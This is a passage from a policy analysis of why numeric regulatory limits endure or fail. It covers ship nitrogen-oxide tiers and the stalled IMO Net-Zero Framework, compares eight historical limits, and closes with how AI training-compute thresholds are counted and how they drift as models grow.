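Nitrogen oxides form mostly from the air in an engine rather than from its fuel. Nitrogen and oxygen combine at very high temperatures, and a slow engine gives them more time to do so. The limits in Annex VI therefore depend on the engine's rated speed, *n*, in revolutions per minute (rpm). Annex VI states them in grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour (g/kWh) of work.

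| Standard | Ships constructed from | Below 130 rpm | 130 to 1,999 rpm | 2,000 rpm and above | At 720 rpm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier I | 2000 | 17.0 | 45 × n^(−0.2) | 9.8 | 12.1 |
| Tier II | 2011 | 14.4 | 44 × n^(−0.23) | 7.7 | 9.7 |
| Tier III, only in certain control areas | 2016 or later, depending on the area | 3.4 | 9 × n^(−0.2) | 2.0 | 2.4 |

A speed of 720 rpm is typical of engines on ferries and smaller cargo ships. For such an engine, 720^(−0.2) is about 0.268, so

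Tier I limit = 45 × 0.268 ≈ 12.1 g/kWh, and Tier III limit = 9 × 0.268 ≈ 2.4 g/kWh.

For Tier II, 720^(−0.23) is about 0.220, so the limit is 44 × 0.220 ≈ 9.7 g/kWh. If the engine runs for ten hours at 3,750 kilowatts on a voyage, it does 37,500 kWh of work. It would then emit about 453 kilograms of nitrogen oxides at the Tier I limit, 363 at Tier II and 91 at Tier III.

Engine makers could meet Tiers I and II by adjusting how fuel burns. They had been building most engines to Tier I since 2000, five years before the annex took effect, because they expected it to apply retroactively. Tier III usually requires separate equipment, most often a catalyst that uses urea to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Crews can switch it off outside the control areas but must log when they do.

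The weak point is the counting rule. An engine does not have to meet the limit at every moment. For most main engines, testers measure emissions at 100%, 75%, 50% and 25% of full power, with weights of 0.2, 0.5, 0.15 and 0.15, and calculate an average per unit of work. An engine does little work at low power, so the 25% measurement accounts for only

(0.15 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.25) ≈ 5%

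of the result. Lower loads do not count at all. Yet ships often run at such loads near ports, where their exhaust reaches the most people, and many have sailed more slowly since 2008 to save fuel.

Catalysts also work poorly at low load because the exhaust is too cool. With ordinary ship fuel, they need exhaust at roughly 300°C. Below that, deposits can clog them, so the control system may stop injecting urea. On-board measurements show that a hot catalyst can remove 80% or more of the nitrogen oxides. The same catalyst may remove hardly any when the ship slows to enter a harbour.

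Ward Van Roy and colleagues (2023) combined remote measurements of ship emissions from several countries around the North Sea and the Baltic. They found that sulphur dioxide emissions had fallen but nitrogen oxide emissions had increased, and that Tier II ships often emitted more than older Tier I ships. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, analysed exhaust plumes and found that Tier III ships emitted far more than 3.4 g/kWh when their engines ran below 25% load. It recommended testing engines at lower loads.

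These findings call for caution because there are still few Tier III ships, and measurements taken from outside a ship rely on an estimate of how hard its engine is working. A single high reading also does not prove a violation, because the limit applies to a weighted average. Annex VI forbids "irrational emission control strategies", which make the equipment less effective in normal use than in the official test, but it allows devices that protect the engine. The test also does not measure emissions at 10% load, so an inspector has no test result to compare with a ship's emissions at that load.

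This counting rule makes Tier III partly ineffective. A new ship could comply fully and still emit nearly as much nitrogen oxide as an old one in the last few miles before port. Governments did not know in 2008 how slowly ships would later sail, but they could have included lower engine loads in the test.

### Ships that are new at sea but old on paper

The rule for when a ship counts as constructed created another gap. For the nitrogen oxide limits, a ship is constructed on the day the shipyard lays the *keel*, traditionally the first part of the hull, or reaches a similar stage. Under Annex VI, assembling 50 tonnes of material or 1% of the structure, whichever is less, is enough. For a ship with 30,000 tonnes of steel, 50 tonnes is less than 0.2%.

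Tier III applies in North American waters to ships constructed from 2016, and in the Baltic and the North Sea to those constructed from 2021. Assembling 50 tonnes of steel is enough to set a ship's construction date, so a ship begun in December 2020 and delivered in 2024 could use a Tier II engine in the Baltic for the next 25 years. Yards laid unusually many keels shortly before the 2016 deadline, and owners legally put ships with early keels into service for years afterwards.

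Another chapter of Annex VI already had a better definition of a new ship. Under its energy-efficiency rules, a ship counts as new if the owner signed the building contract in 2013 or later, if there was no contract and the yard laid the keel in July 2013 or later, or if the yard delivered the ship in July 2015 or later. The delivery date prevents owners from gaining much by laying a keel early. Governments used a similar three-part test for nitrogen oxides when they created a control area in the Norwegian Sea. That area and one in the Canadian Arctic went through tacit acceptance. IMO set 1 September 2025 as the acceptance date and March 2026 for entry into force. The new test does not apply to the older control areas, so ships with early keels can still use Tier II engines there.

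Governments have also begun to tighten the rules for testing engines with several control settings, which a crew can use to trade fuel consumption against emissions. In April 2025, the committee adopted changes to the technical code on how to test these engines. According to IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its eighty-third session*, the changes were due to count as accepted on 1 September 2026 unless enough parties objected. A related change to Annex VI got caught up in a dispute about climate policy.

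### The Net-Zero Framework

At the same meeting in April 2025, the committee approved a draft of the Net-Zero Framework. IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee, 83rd session (MEPC 83), 7-11 April 2025* (2025) describes it as the first in the world to combine mandatory emissions limits with greenhouse gas pricing across an entire industry.

The framework would limit a ship's greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy, counting emissions from making the fuel as well as burning it. Each year would have a base target and a stricter direct target. For 2028, these are 4% and 17% below a reference level of 93.3 grams per megajoule. A ship that missed either target would have to buy *remedial units*, at $380 per tonne for emissions above the base target and $100 per tonne for those between the two targets.

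Suppose a ship uses 400 million megajoules in 2028, roughly the energy in 10,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, at exactly the reference level. It is 3.73 grams per megajoule above the base target, which makes 1,493 tonnes over the year. Another 12.13 grams per megajoule, or 4,852 tonnes, lie between the two targets. The owner would pay

(1,493 × $380) + (4,852 × $100) ≈ $1.05 million.

The money would go into a fund to reward cleaner fuels and help developing countries. The sulphur limit, by contrast, raises costs for shipowners without collecting revenue for an international body.

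The committee met again in October 2025 to adopt the framework. The United States, which had stayed away in April, asked it to use explicit acceptance. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia thought governments were so divided that a slower procedure was appropriate. The United States accused supporters of using tacit acceptance to stifle debate. Denmark, Canada, Kenya and others wanted to keep tacit acceptance, and Brazil said explicit acceptance sometimes did not work. China had backed the framework the day before but seemed to favour explicit acceptance.

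Explicit acceptance would probably have ended the framework even without a vote against it. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by BIMCO, a large shipowners' association, explains that the text set fixed dates shortly after the end of a 16-month tacit acceptance period. If ratification had taken five years, some requirements might have begun before the framework was in force.

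The committee never voted on the question. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year, and the motion passed 57 to 49, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*. The delay also held up three uncontroversial amendments in the same package, including the change to the nitrogen oxide rules and the creation of a control area in the North-East Atlantic.

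### No decision in December 2026

Support for the framework seemed to recover in the spring of 2026. University College London counted 59 states that wanted to keep it as the basis for talks, according to the news site ENGINE. The committee adopted the North-East Atlantic control area separately (Marine Log's *More to MEPC 84 than NZF*). It planned to resume the adjourned session on 4 December (IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026)).

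A working group then met in November but did not agree on a common text. Most of the states that spoke still favoured the original design, according to UCL in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026), but support had grown for letting shipowners finance projects directly instead of paying into a fund. On 30 November, the first day of the committee's regular meeting, IMO extended that meeting to include the day it had reserved for the vote.

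The committee therefore ended on 4 December without adopting the framework. It agreed on a three-page outline that will be the starting point for a new legal text. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) reports that IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, told members the outline was "not agreed text". Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline replaces the two targets with a single one, which would split into two on a date not yet set, and leaves the size of the cuts open.

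The outline adds an option, based on an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq, for companies to invest in projects that reduce shipping emissions. They could earn a return, so a company might profit from missing its target. One delegate told Carbon Brief that nobody really knew how this was supposed to work.

Governments are also considering regular reviews of the targets based on how much clean fuel is available (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). The sulphur limit had one such review, which governments ordered after they had agreed on the number. This time, they would be adding reviews to a schedule whose numbers they still have to negotiate.

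### Why the quick procedure did not help

Tacit acceptance saves time only after the committee has adopted an amendment, and adoption requires two thirds of the parties voting. If 106 parties had voted on the framework in October 2025, supporters would have needed 71 votes, but only 49 states voted to continue the meeting. This suggests that supporters were well short, although some states may have wanted a delay without opposing the framework.

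The objection period could have been another obstacle. The Maritime Executive reports that large flag states had joined the opposition by late 2026, and a few of them together could account for nearly half of world tonnage. Pressure from outside the procedure also mattered. The chair of the US Federal Maritime Commission reportedly threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from countries that supported the framework.

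Opponents also have a legal argument. MARPOL requires an amendment to an annex to relate to the substance of that annex, and several delegations said that mandatory payments fall outside Annex VI, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). Putting them in a new annex would require explicit acceptance. BIMCO notes that IMO's lawyers had advised that Annex VI could contain the payments if the parties so decided. The United States was still entitled to ask for explicit acceptance, because MARPOL lets the committee choose it when adopting an amendment. But the supporters' complaint about timing seems fair, since nobody had raised the matter until the week of the vote.

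Climate rules could pass by tacit acceptance, as the 2021 amendments on carbon intensity had. But the framework would go further by requiring fuels that are scarce and expensive. Biofuels made up 1.2% of the ship fuel reported to IMO for 2025. Refineries in 2008, by contrast, already knew how to make the fuel they would need to supply, and had more than eleven years to produce it. The proposed fund also turned a pollution standard into a dispute about who pays whom.

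Dominguez defended the decision not to vote, saying a forced result could make it harder to agree on the detailed rules needed afterwards. Pacific islands had already compromised by accepting the framework instead of a flat levy on emissions, and Tonga warned that the outline only postponed the main disputes. Shipowners' groups wanted a global rule soon so companies would know which ships and fuels to invest in.

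The committee will hold a one-day session on 8 April 2027 and a regular meeting from 11 to 14 October, after which the adjourned session could resume. Under the current plan, the new rules would enter into force in 2029 and the first compliance period would begin on 1 January 2030. Because tacit acceptance takes at least 16 months, adoption in October 2027 would allow entry into force in February 2029. If adoption were delayed by another year, the rules could not take effect until February 2030, a month after ships were due to start complying.

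## Which features went with durability

Tacit acceptance, a quick procedure for revising limits, helped governments cut the sulphur in ship fuel but didn't help the Net-Zero Framework. The procedure therefore can't by itself explain why some numeric limits last. At least five other features could matter: a stable link between the measured quantity and the harm, a direct measure instead of a proxy, independent observation, coverage of all the relevant parties, and compliance that those parties can afford.

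### Eight limits and six features

The table begins with the five limits critics cite as failures and ends with the three that held. A stable link means that one counted unit stood for about as much harm at the end of the limit's life as at the start. Easy revision means that governments could change the number without each having to ratify the change.

| Limit | Stable link | Direct measure | Independent observation | Easy revision | All relevant parties | Affordable compliance |
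|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline cap of 1929 | No: inflation shrank its value | Yes: it capped the payments themselves | Yes: courts heard the claims | No: changes needed ratification | Yes: most countries with airlines joined | Yes: it saved airlines money |
| Blue whale unit | No: a unit could be a common species or a rare one | No: it counted oil, not surviving whales | No: fleets reported their own catches | Yes: members could vote every season | Yes: the main Antarctic fleets, except around 1960 | No: whalers had no substitute to sell |
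| Computer thresholds | No: ordinary chips caught up | No: one machine's speed stood in for weapons work | No: buyers could link machines unseen | Yes: governments could act within months | Yes: members made most fast computers | No: they soon covered ordinary exports |
| Washington battleship tonnage | Yes: battleships remained the standard of naval strength | Yes: it counted the ships themselves | Yes: nobody could build one in secret | No: changes needed a new treaty | Yes: the five leading navies | Yes: it cut building costs |
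| Kyoto allowances for Russia and Ukraine | Yes: a tonne of gas warms the planet about as much each year | Yes: it counted emissions | Yes: outside experts reviewed the figures | No: the correction took eight years to enter into force | No: the United States stayed out | Yes: emissions had already fallen |
| New START warheads | Yes: a warhead stayed as destructive | Yes: inspectors counted actual warheads | Yes: inspections and satellites | No: both countries had to approve changes | No: China was outside | Yes: Russia already complied |
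| Ozone schedules | Yes: the chemistry is fixed | No: consumption stood in for emissions | Yes: stations measure the air | Yes: adjustments bind every party | Yes: every country eventually joined | Yes: substitutes proved cheap |
| Sulphur in ship fuel | Yes: a tonne always makes two of sulphur dioxide | Yes: nearly all of it leaves the funnel | Yes: sensors can read exhaust plumes | Yes: changes pass unless enough states object | Yes: ports apply it to all visiting ships | Yes: refineries knew how to make the fuel |

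Several of these answers are debatable. The Washington Treaty did not limit the number of cruisers and New START did not count stored warheads, so a stricter judge could say that neither had a direct measure. Under Kyoto, governments compiled their own emissions figures and outside experts mostly checked the method. China's arsenal was small enough in 2010 for New START's negotiators to leave it aside.

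Given those answers, all three successes had a stable link, independent observation and affordable compliance. The blue whale unit and the computer thresholds had none of these. The stable link distinguishes the two groups best, because three of the five failures lacked it. One of the other two failures is the battleship cap, which achieved most of what a cap on battleships could.

### Exceptions to every feature

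Ease of revision is a poor predictor of durability on its own. New START's limit of 1,550 warheads lasted its full term and was never changed in fifteen years. It needed little correction because it started close to what both governments could accept, and they plan nuclear forces over decades. The whaling commission could change its quota every season, but most of the votes belonged to governments whose fleets would lose from a cut, and the power to revise the quota made little difference while those governments still opposed cutting it.

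The ozone treaty shows the value of being able to revise limits. Its first schedule would have let chlorine keep building up in the atmosphere. If the 1987 text had been as hard to amend as the airline convention, critics might cite it as another case in which negotiators set a weak limit and could not fix it.

Kyoto failed even though the science behind its unit of measurement was stable. A tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect whichever country emits it, and no discovery after 1997 undermined that unit. The problem was the baseline for Russia and Ukraine.

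A direct measure was not enough to make a limit last, nor was it always necessary. The airline cap limited exactly what the airlines wanted to limit, but it did not last. The ozone treaty limited consumption as a proxy for emissions, which worked because most of the gas a country consumes eventually escapes. The computer thresholds were a worse proxy because buyers could get around them by using clusters.

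Independent observation helps against cheating, which was not the main problem with the airline cap or Kyoto's baseline. Better monitoring would only have confirmed that everyone was complying with a bad number. A limit can also survive for a time after observation weakens, as New START's did after 2022.

Broad coverage had the weakest link to durability. The whaling quota covered nearly all the relevant fleets and failed, while New START held without China. An absent party matters only to the extent that it can undo what the members achieve. The ozone treaty's trade bans on non-members and the shipping treaty's port inspections of non-members' ships reduced that danger.

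Both demanding and undemanding limits can be cheap to meet. The ozone schedule required a complete phase-out, but substitutes made it cheap to follow, whereas Russia's Kyoto allowance was cheap because it required nothing. Cost also influences which limits governments write. Mitchell suggests that they may ban a harmful activity when reasonably priced alternatives exist and otherwise only restrain its growth. A cheap alternative may therefore explain both why a limit was ambitious and why it succeeded.

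New START and Kyoto's allowances match on all six features, but New START held and the allowances did not work as intended. So no rule based on these features alone could sort all eight cases correctly. Treating China as unimportant in 2010 makes New START match the Washington Treaty instead, but the problem largely remains. The features leave out how well negotiators chose the initial limits. Russia had little room under its warhead limit but far more emission allowances than it needed.

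### Can easy revision replace a stable link?

Governments could revise the whaling quota and the computer thresholds, but neither limit worked, so being revisable was not enough without the other feature. Limits did not need both features, since New START did not have the two together and still did not fail.

| | Easy to revise | Hard to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Stable link | Ozone and sulphur held | New START held, Washington's cap lasted its term, Kyoto's baseline misfired |
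| Unstable link | The blue whale unit and the computer thresholds failed | The airline cap failed |

The pattern suggests that a limit with a stable link can last without revision if the first number is roughly right. If the first number is wrong, governments can correct it when the limit is easy to revise. If the link is unstable, changing the number may never be enough.

Between 1987 and 1992, scientists learned more about how chlorine destroys ozone, but the process itself did not change. Each finding stayed valid, so successive revisions of the limits could move towards a final answer, which for CFCs was zero. By contrast, the relationship between a computer's speed and the danger from its sale kept changing, so governments kept raising the threshold without getting closer to a lasting number.

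The airline limits are an exception. Because of inflation, a limit set in money has no stable link to the loss it is meant to cover, yet the inflation review in the Montreal Convention of 1999 has kept its limits roughly in line with prices. The older convention covered the same industry and the same kind of claim, so this is one of the fairest comparisons available. The review works because inflation is easy to measure and governments agreed in advance how to correct for it. Easy revision can therefore make up for the lack of a stable link when there is an agreed index to measure the change, but the limits on whaling and computer exports had no such index.

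### Short terms and planned renegotiation

Governments can sign a short-term treaty and renegotiate when it expires, instead of changing a numeric limit while the treaty is in force. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models when they should do so. In the model, the parties learn an agreement's value only by using it.

Two states know that an agreement will produce a total gain *g*. They expect the first to receive *m* and the second the rest, but the actual division is

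first state's gain = *m* + *e*

second state's gain = *g* − (*m* + *e*).

Neither state knows *e* beforehand, and it stays the same once the agreement begins. Each state's fortunes also vary from year to year for unrelated reasons, and this variation is called noise in the model. In an example from Koremenos, two states expect $12.5 billion each from a joint research venture. One then finds that its national income is $50 billion higher than expected. At first it cannot tell whether the venture or a good harvest is responsible, but over several years the effect of harvests averages out and *e* becomes easier to estimate.

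The states can sign one long agreement, or sign a short one and then renegotiate. Renegotiating takes resources, but it lets them restore the division they originally expected. In the model, greater uncertainty about *e* makes a short term more attractive, because a state risks being stuck with a bad share. More noise makes a short term less attractive, because the states would have learned little by the time they renegotiated. If they do plan to renegotiate in a noisy environment, they should wait longer first.

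Koremenos illustrated this with a simulation in which two states expect to split a gain of 8 units equally but may end up with 6 and 2. As uneven splits become more likely, the states start to prefer planned renegotiation. The long agreement loses value abruptly at the points where the state with the smaller share would rather break it than continue.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fits the model fairly well. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely, and they had little to lose. Countries giving up the option of nuclear weapons, such as West Germany and Italy, did not know whether the treaty would damage their security or their civilian nuclear industries. Italy proposed a fixed term with automatic renewals. The compromise was a term of 25 years from 1970, with reviews every five years and a conference at the end to decide on an extension. In 1995, the parties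 extended the treaty indefinitely.

That treaty mostly bans things, but coffee exporters used the same approach for numeric limits. A 1962 agreement set export quotas to hold up coffee prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that the short term made a deal possible because each exporter could accept its quota for a few years. Governments redistributed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. Counting each expired coffee agreement as a failure would overlook about 25 years of cooperation.

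Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, tested the theory on randomly chosen agreements and found that states use fixed terms more often when uncertainty is greater. This is good evidence about what governments choose, but weaker evidence that fixed terms make limits last, because the study does not compare similar agreements with and without them.

The model also assumes that the two sides' bargaining power stays the same, so renegotiation can restore the original division. Koremenos notes that planned renegotiation is worth less if power shifts. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to grow stronger gives something up by agreeing to terms that make it hard to leave. That would give China a reason to avoid a long-lasting warhead ceiling while its arsenal is growing. A short term also carries the risk that the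 parties will not agree on what comes next, as the end of New START shows.

### Planned adaptation

An expiry date forces governments to reconsider a number, but it doesn't give them better evidence for choosing the next one. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) searched for American programmes that committed in advance to re-examining a rule from scratch and made a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review. They call this combination *planned adaptation*.

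Researchers collected 32 federal initiatives for revisiting rules, using a survey by two government lawyers and suggestions from officials and others. They dropped more than half because they could not confirm that agencies had carried them out or changed any substantive rules. The dropped initiatives included six promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some of the remaining programmes changed rules without collecting evidence, while others collected evidence but changed no rules. For example, the highway safety agency published studies of how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used the studies to adjust a rule.

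Only five programmes qualified: air quality, aircraft safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition. That is 16% of the initiatives, but the share among all American rules must be far smaller, because the researchers looked for programmes that seemed likely to qualify.

Congress ordered a scientific review of each air quality standard every five years. The Environmental Protection Agency often missed the deadline and began several reviews only after lawsuits. Even so, it completed reviews for six pollutants, then tightened some standards and relaxed others. For airborne particles, it also changed what it measured. The first standard covered all suspended particles. After studies linked the smaller ones most strongly to disease, the agency moved to particles under 10 micrometres across, and later to those under 2.5. The computer thresholds and the whaling quota also needed a change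 of unit, long before they got one. Voting on a new whaling quota each season changed the number but not the unit.

All five programmes separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who decided on the rule. After cargo doors failed on some DC-10 airliners in 1974, Congress made the board that investigates air accidents independent of the transport department. Pressure for such arrangements generally came from outside the agencies. McCray and colleagues found no agency that had enthusiastically promoted a system for correcting its own rules.

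They also name the Montreal Protocol and the whaling convention as treaties with provisions for planned adaptation. The Montreal Protocol has the best record among the eight limits and the whaling convention perhaps the worst, so these provisions can't be sufficient. The whaling commission received scientific advice, but for years its members did not act on it.

### What flexibility costs

Each revision gives the losers of the last negotiation another chance. That helped keep African exporters in the coffee agreements, but it also forced Brazil to defend its share repeatedly. Officials told McCray and colleagues that regulators can look weak when they reverse themselves, and that reviewing old rules uses money the agency needs for new ones. They also said it may seem unfair to punish a company for breaking a rule that the agency is about to relax.

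Repeated revision favours groups that can afford repeated lobbying. McCray and colleagues speculate that public-interest groups support regular reviews less than one might expect because they fear being outmatched each time a rule is reopened. *The Domestic Politics of Institutional Design* argues that clauses letting countries suspend trade commitments, another form of flexibility, help industries that compete with imports and burden exporters.

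The effect on investment is easy to calculate. Suppose a refinery can spend $500 million on equipment that will earn an extra $100 million a year for ten years, as long as a fuel limit remains in force. If the limit is certain to stay, the refinery earns $1 billion. If there is a 20% chance each year that governments will drop it for good, the expected earnings, ignoring interest, are

$100 million × (0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8¹⁰) ≈ $357 million.

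The owner would not build. With a 5% chance each year, expected earnings would be about $762 million and the investment would still make sense.

So the damage depends on what governments can change and how suddenly. The review of the sulphur limit, for example, could have delayed the limit but not changed the number. Most early ozone revisions made the schedule stricter, which rewarded companies that had invested in substitutes. *Contracting on Time* (2005), a theoretical paper, finds that a buyer and a seller can invest efficiently under fixed-term contracts they constantly renegotiate, or under a permanent contract that either can end with advance notice. A refinery has no such contract with the governments that set its limit, but long notice would help it for much the same reason.

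A fixed rule can discourage investment too, in this case in research. McCray and colleagues point out that few people will pay to study a question that regulators consider closed. Congress added money for a ten-year research programme to inform the scheduled reviews of the particle standard.

In *The optimal design of international trade institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner use a model to argue that escape clauses make trade agreements more durable, provided that a country accepts a penalty agreed in advance when it uses one. If the penalty is too small, countries use the clause constantly. By that standard, opting out of a whaling quota was too easy, whereas a country that left the ozone treaty could lose its trade in the controlled chemicals.

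### How much eight cases can show

Six yes-or-no features allow 64 combinations, and the eight limits cover only six of them. For example, no case shows what happens when a limit has a stable link and is easy to revise, but the parties cannot afford it.

With so few cases, a pattern can also appear by luck. If we picked three of the eight limits at random and called them the successes, there would be 56 possible draws. All three limits would have a stable link in 10 of those draws (18%), and they would share at least one of the six features in 36 (64%). That the real successes share three features is therefore weak evidence that any of those features made them last.

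The table also suffers from selection bias, because its three successes and five failures were chosen for their outcomes. Anyone filling in such a table also knows how each case turned out, which makes it tempting to see a stable link in a success and a faulty proxy in a failure.

Comparing more similar limits can remove some of these problems. The limits on sulphur and nitrogen oxides shared a treaty, a revision procedure and an adoption date, so it is more plausible that the engine test explains much of the difference in their results. Mitchell counted eight multilateral agreements on high-seas tuna, two of which never entered into force. Their members have tried catch quotas, minimum fish sizes, closed seasons and limits on fishing effort. Similar fleets catch the fish for the same world market, so a difference in results would be easier to trace to the rules. But if every agreement has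 the same feature, such as a scientific committee, comparing them cannot show what happens without it.

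## How training-compute thresholds work and how they drift

Rules based on training compute are too new for anyone to know how long they will last. The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable only on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). But governments settled on the main numbers in 2023, long enough ago to show how quickly such numbers can go out of date.

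### Why regulators count operations

Regulators would ideally choose which models to scrutinize based on how much harm they could do, but nobody can test a model before it exists. A company knows roughly how much computation it will use, because it has to reserve the chips in advance. The EU's AI Act relies on this knowledge. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* explains that, under the Act's preamble, companies are expected to know before they finish developing a model that it will pass the threshold.

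Training compute is also a useful proxy for capability, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), because it is linked to how well models do on standard tests. Training is also easier to monitor than use. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

A simple approximation gives the total for a language model. The model consists of *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text split into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations in all:

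training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is close to a real case. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

One can also start from the hardware. If 16,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second for 70 days, the total is

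16,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (70 × 86,400) ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the formula should count only the parameters used for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly put the model far above the threshold.

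Outsiders often lack even these inputs. When a company publishes too little, Epoch AI estimates the computation used to train a language model from its test scores. In checks against known cases, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could easily appear to have used half or twice that. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, but it rates only nine of the estimates as high-precision. Inflection-2.5, one of the others, was a close call. Its developer said it had used 40% of GPT-4's computation, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. But Epoch AI put it at 10²⁵ because it performed better than an earlier model whose developer had reported that amount.

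The legal count also depends on which operations belong to a model. The AI Act counts cumulative computation, including pre-training, later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. If another company uses more than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP to modify a model already above the threshold, the EU's guidelines presume that the company takes on the strictest duties. Pinsent Masons reports that the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, knew of no modification that large when it set the figure.

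### The thresholds in force and proposed

| Rule | Training operations | What passing the number brings | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | 10²³, as a guide | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Model testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | In force |
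| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Incident reports, plus a published safety framework for developers with revenue above $500 million | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | A published safety framework and incident reports for large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the federal government on training and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
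| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10²⁶ | Export controls on the trained model | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| Two proposed international agreements | 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ | Licensing or monitoring above the lower number and a ban above the higher | Not adopted |

No treaty caps training computation. Every threshold now in force triggers legal requirements under domestic or EU law. The EU's AI Act applies in 27 countries, but its threshold only places duties on model providers and does not limit how much computation anyone there may use.

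Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the category of models with systemic risk. The company should estimate the total before a large training run and notify the Commission if the total will pass the threshold, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. The company can argue that its model is an exception, but if the Commission disagrees, the duties for that category still apply. The Commission can also place a model below 10²⁵ FLOP in the category for other reasons, such as its number of users.

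The two American state laws combine the threshold with a revenue test, so a small company that passes 10²⁶ has fewer duties or none. The 2023 federal order had no revenue test, but it set a second threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because the government worried about much smaller models in that field.

President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025. The first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, released the following month. So, as far as is publicly known, no company released a model above the order's main threshold while it was in force, although companies also had to report training they were still planning.

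Under one of the treaty proposals, which Barnett analyses, states would instead prohibit any training run above a set amount of computation. To make this possible, they would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips, with international checks. They would also restrict research that made the threshold less effective, such as work on training a model across many scattered clusters.

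### More models cross a fixed line

EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. The largest model of that year, Google's Gemini Ultra, had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, from early 2025, used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 46 times the threshold. Ordinary commercial models began to pass a threshold that only a handful of models had once exceeded, much as ordinary business machines caught up with the export thresholds for computers.

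Two forecasts from the spring of 2025 estimate how many models will pass the thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start from the world's total computation for AI, which they expect to grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. They assign 40% of it to training models for release, falling to 30% from 2027, and divide that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of all training computation. As the largest model grows, this group moves up with it and passes one fixed threshold after another.

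Epoch AI starts from the largest training run instead. It projects how much companies will spend on hardware, how much computation a dollar will buy and how long training will last. In its middle scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold in about 18 months. Its low and high scenarios differ mainly in how much companies invest and how many of them can keep up with the leader.

| | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
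|---|---|---|
| Count in April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| Epoch AI, start of 2027 | – | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI, start of 2030 | – | 235 (61 to 528) |

The forecasts agree fairly well. If the count in Epoch AI's middle scenario grows steadily from 30 to 235, it would reach about 120 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. But both forecasts rely on the same database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

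The available counts are too old to test the forecasts. The newest entries on Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10²⁵ date from about mid-2025, and the list names another 22 that might also be above it. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold in the coming months. That fits the forecasts, but it is also an expectation rather than a count.

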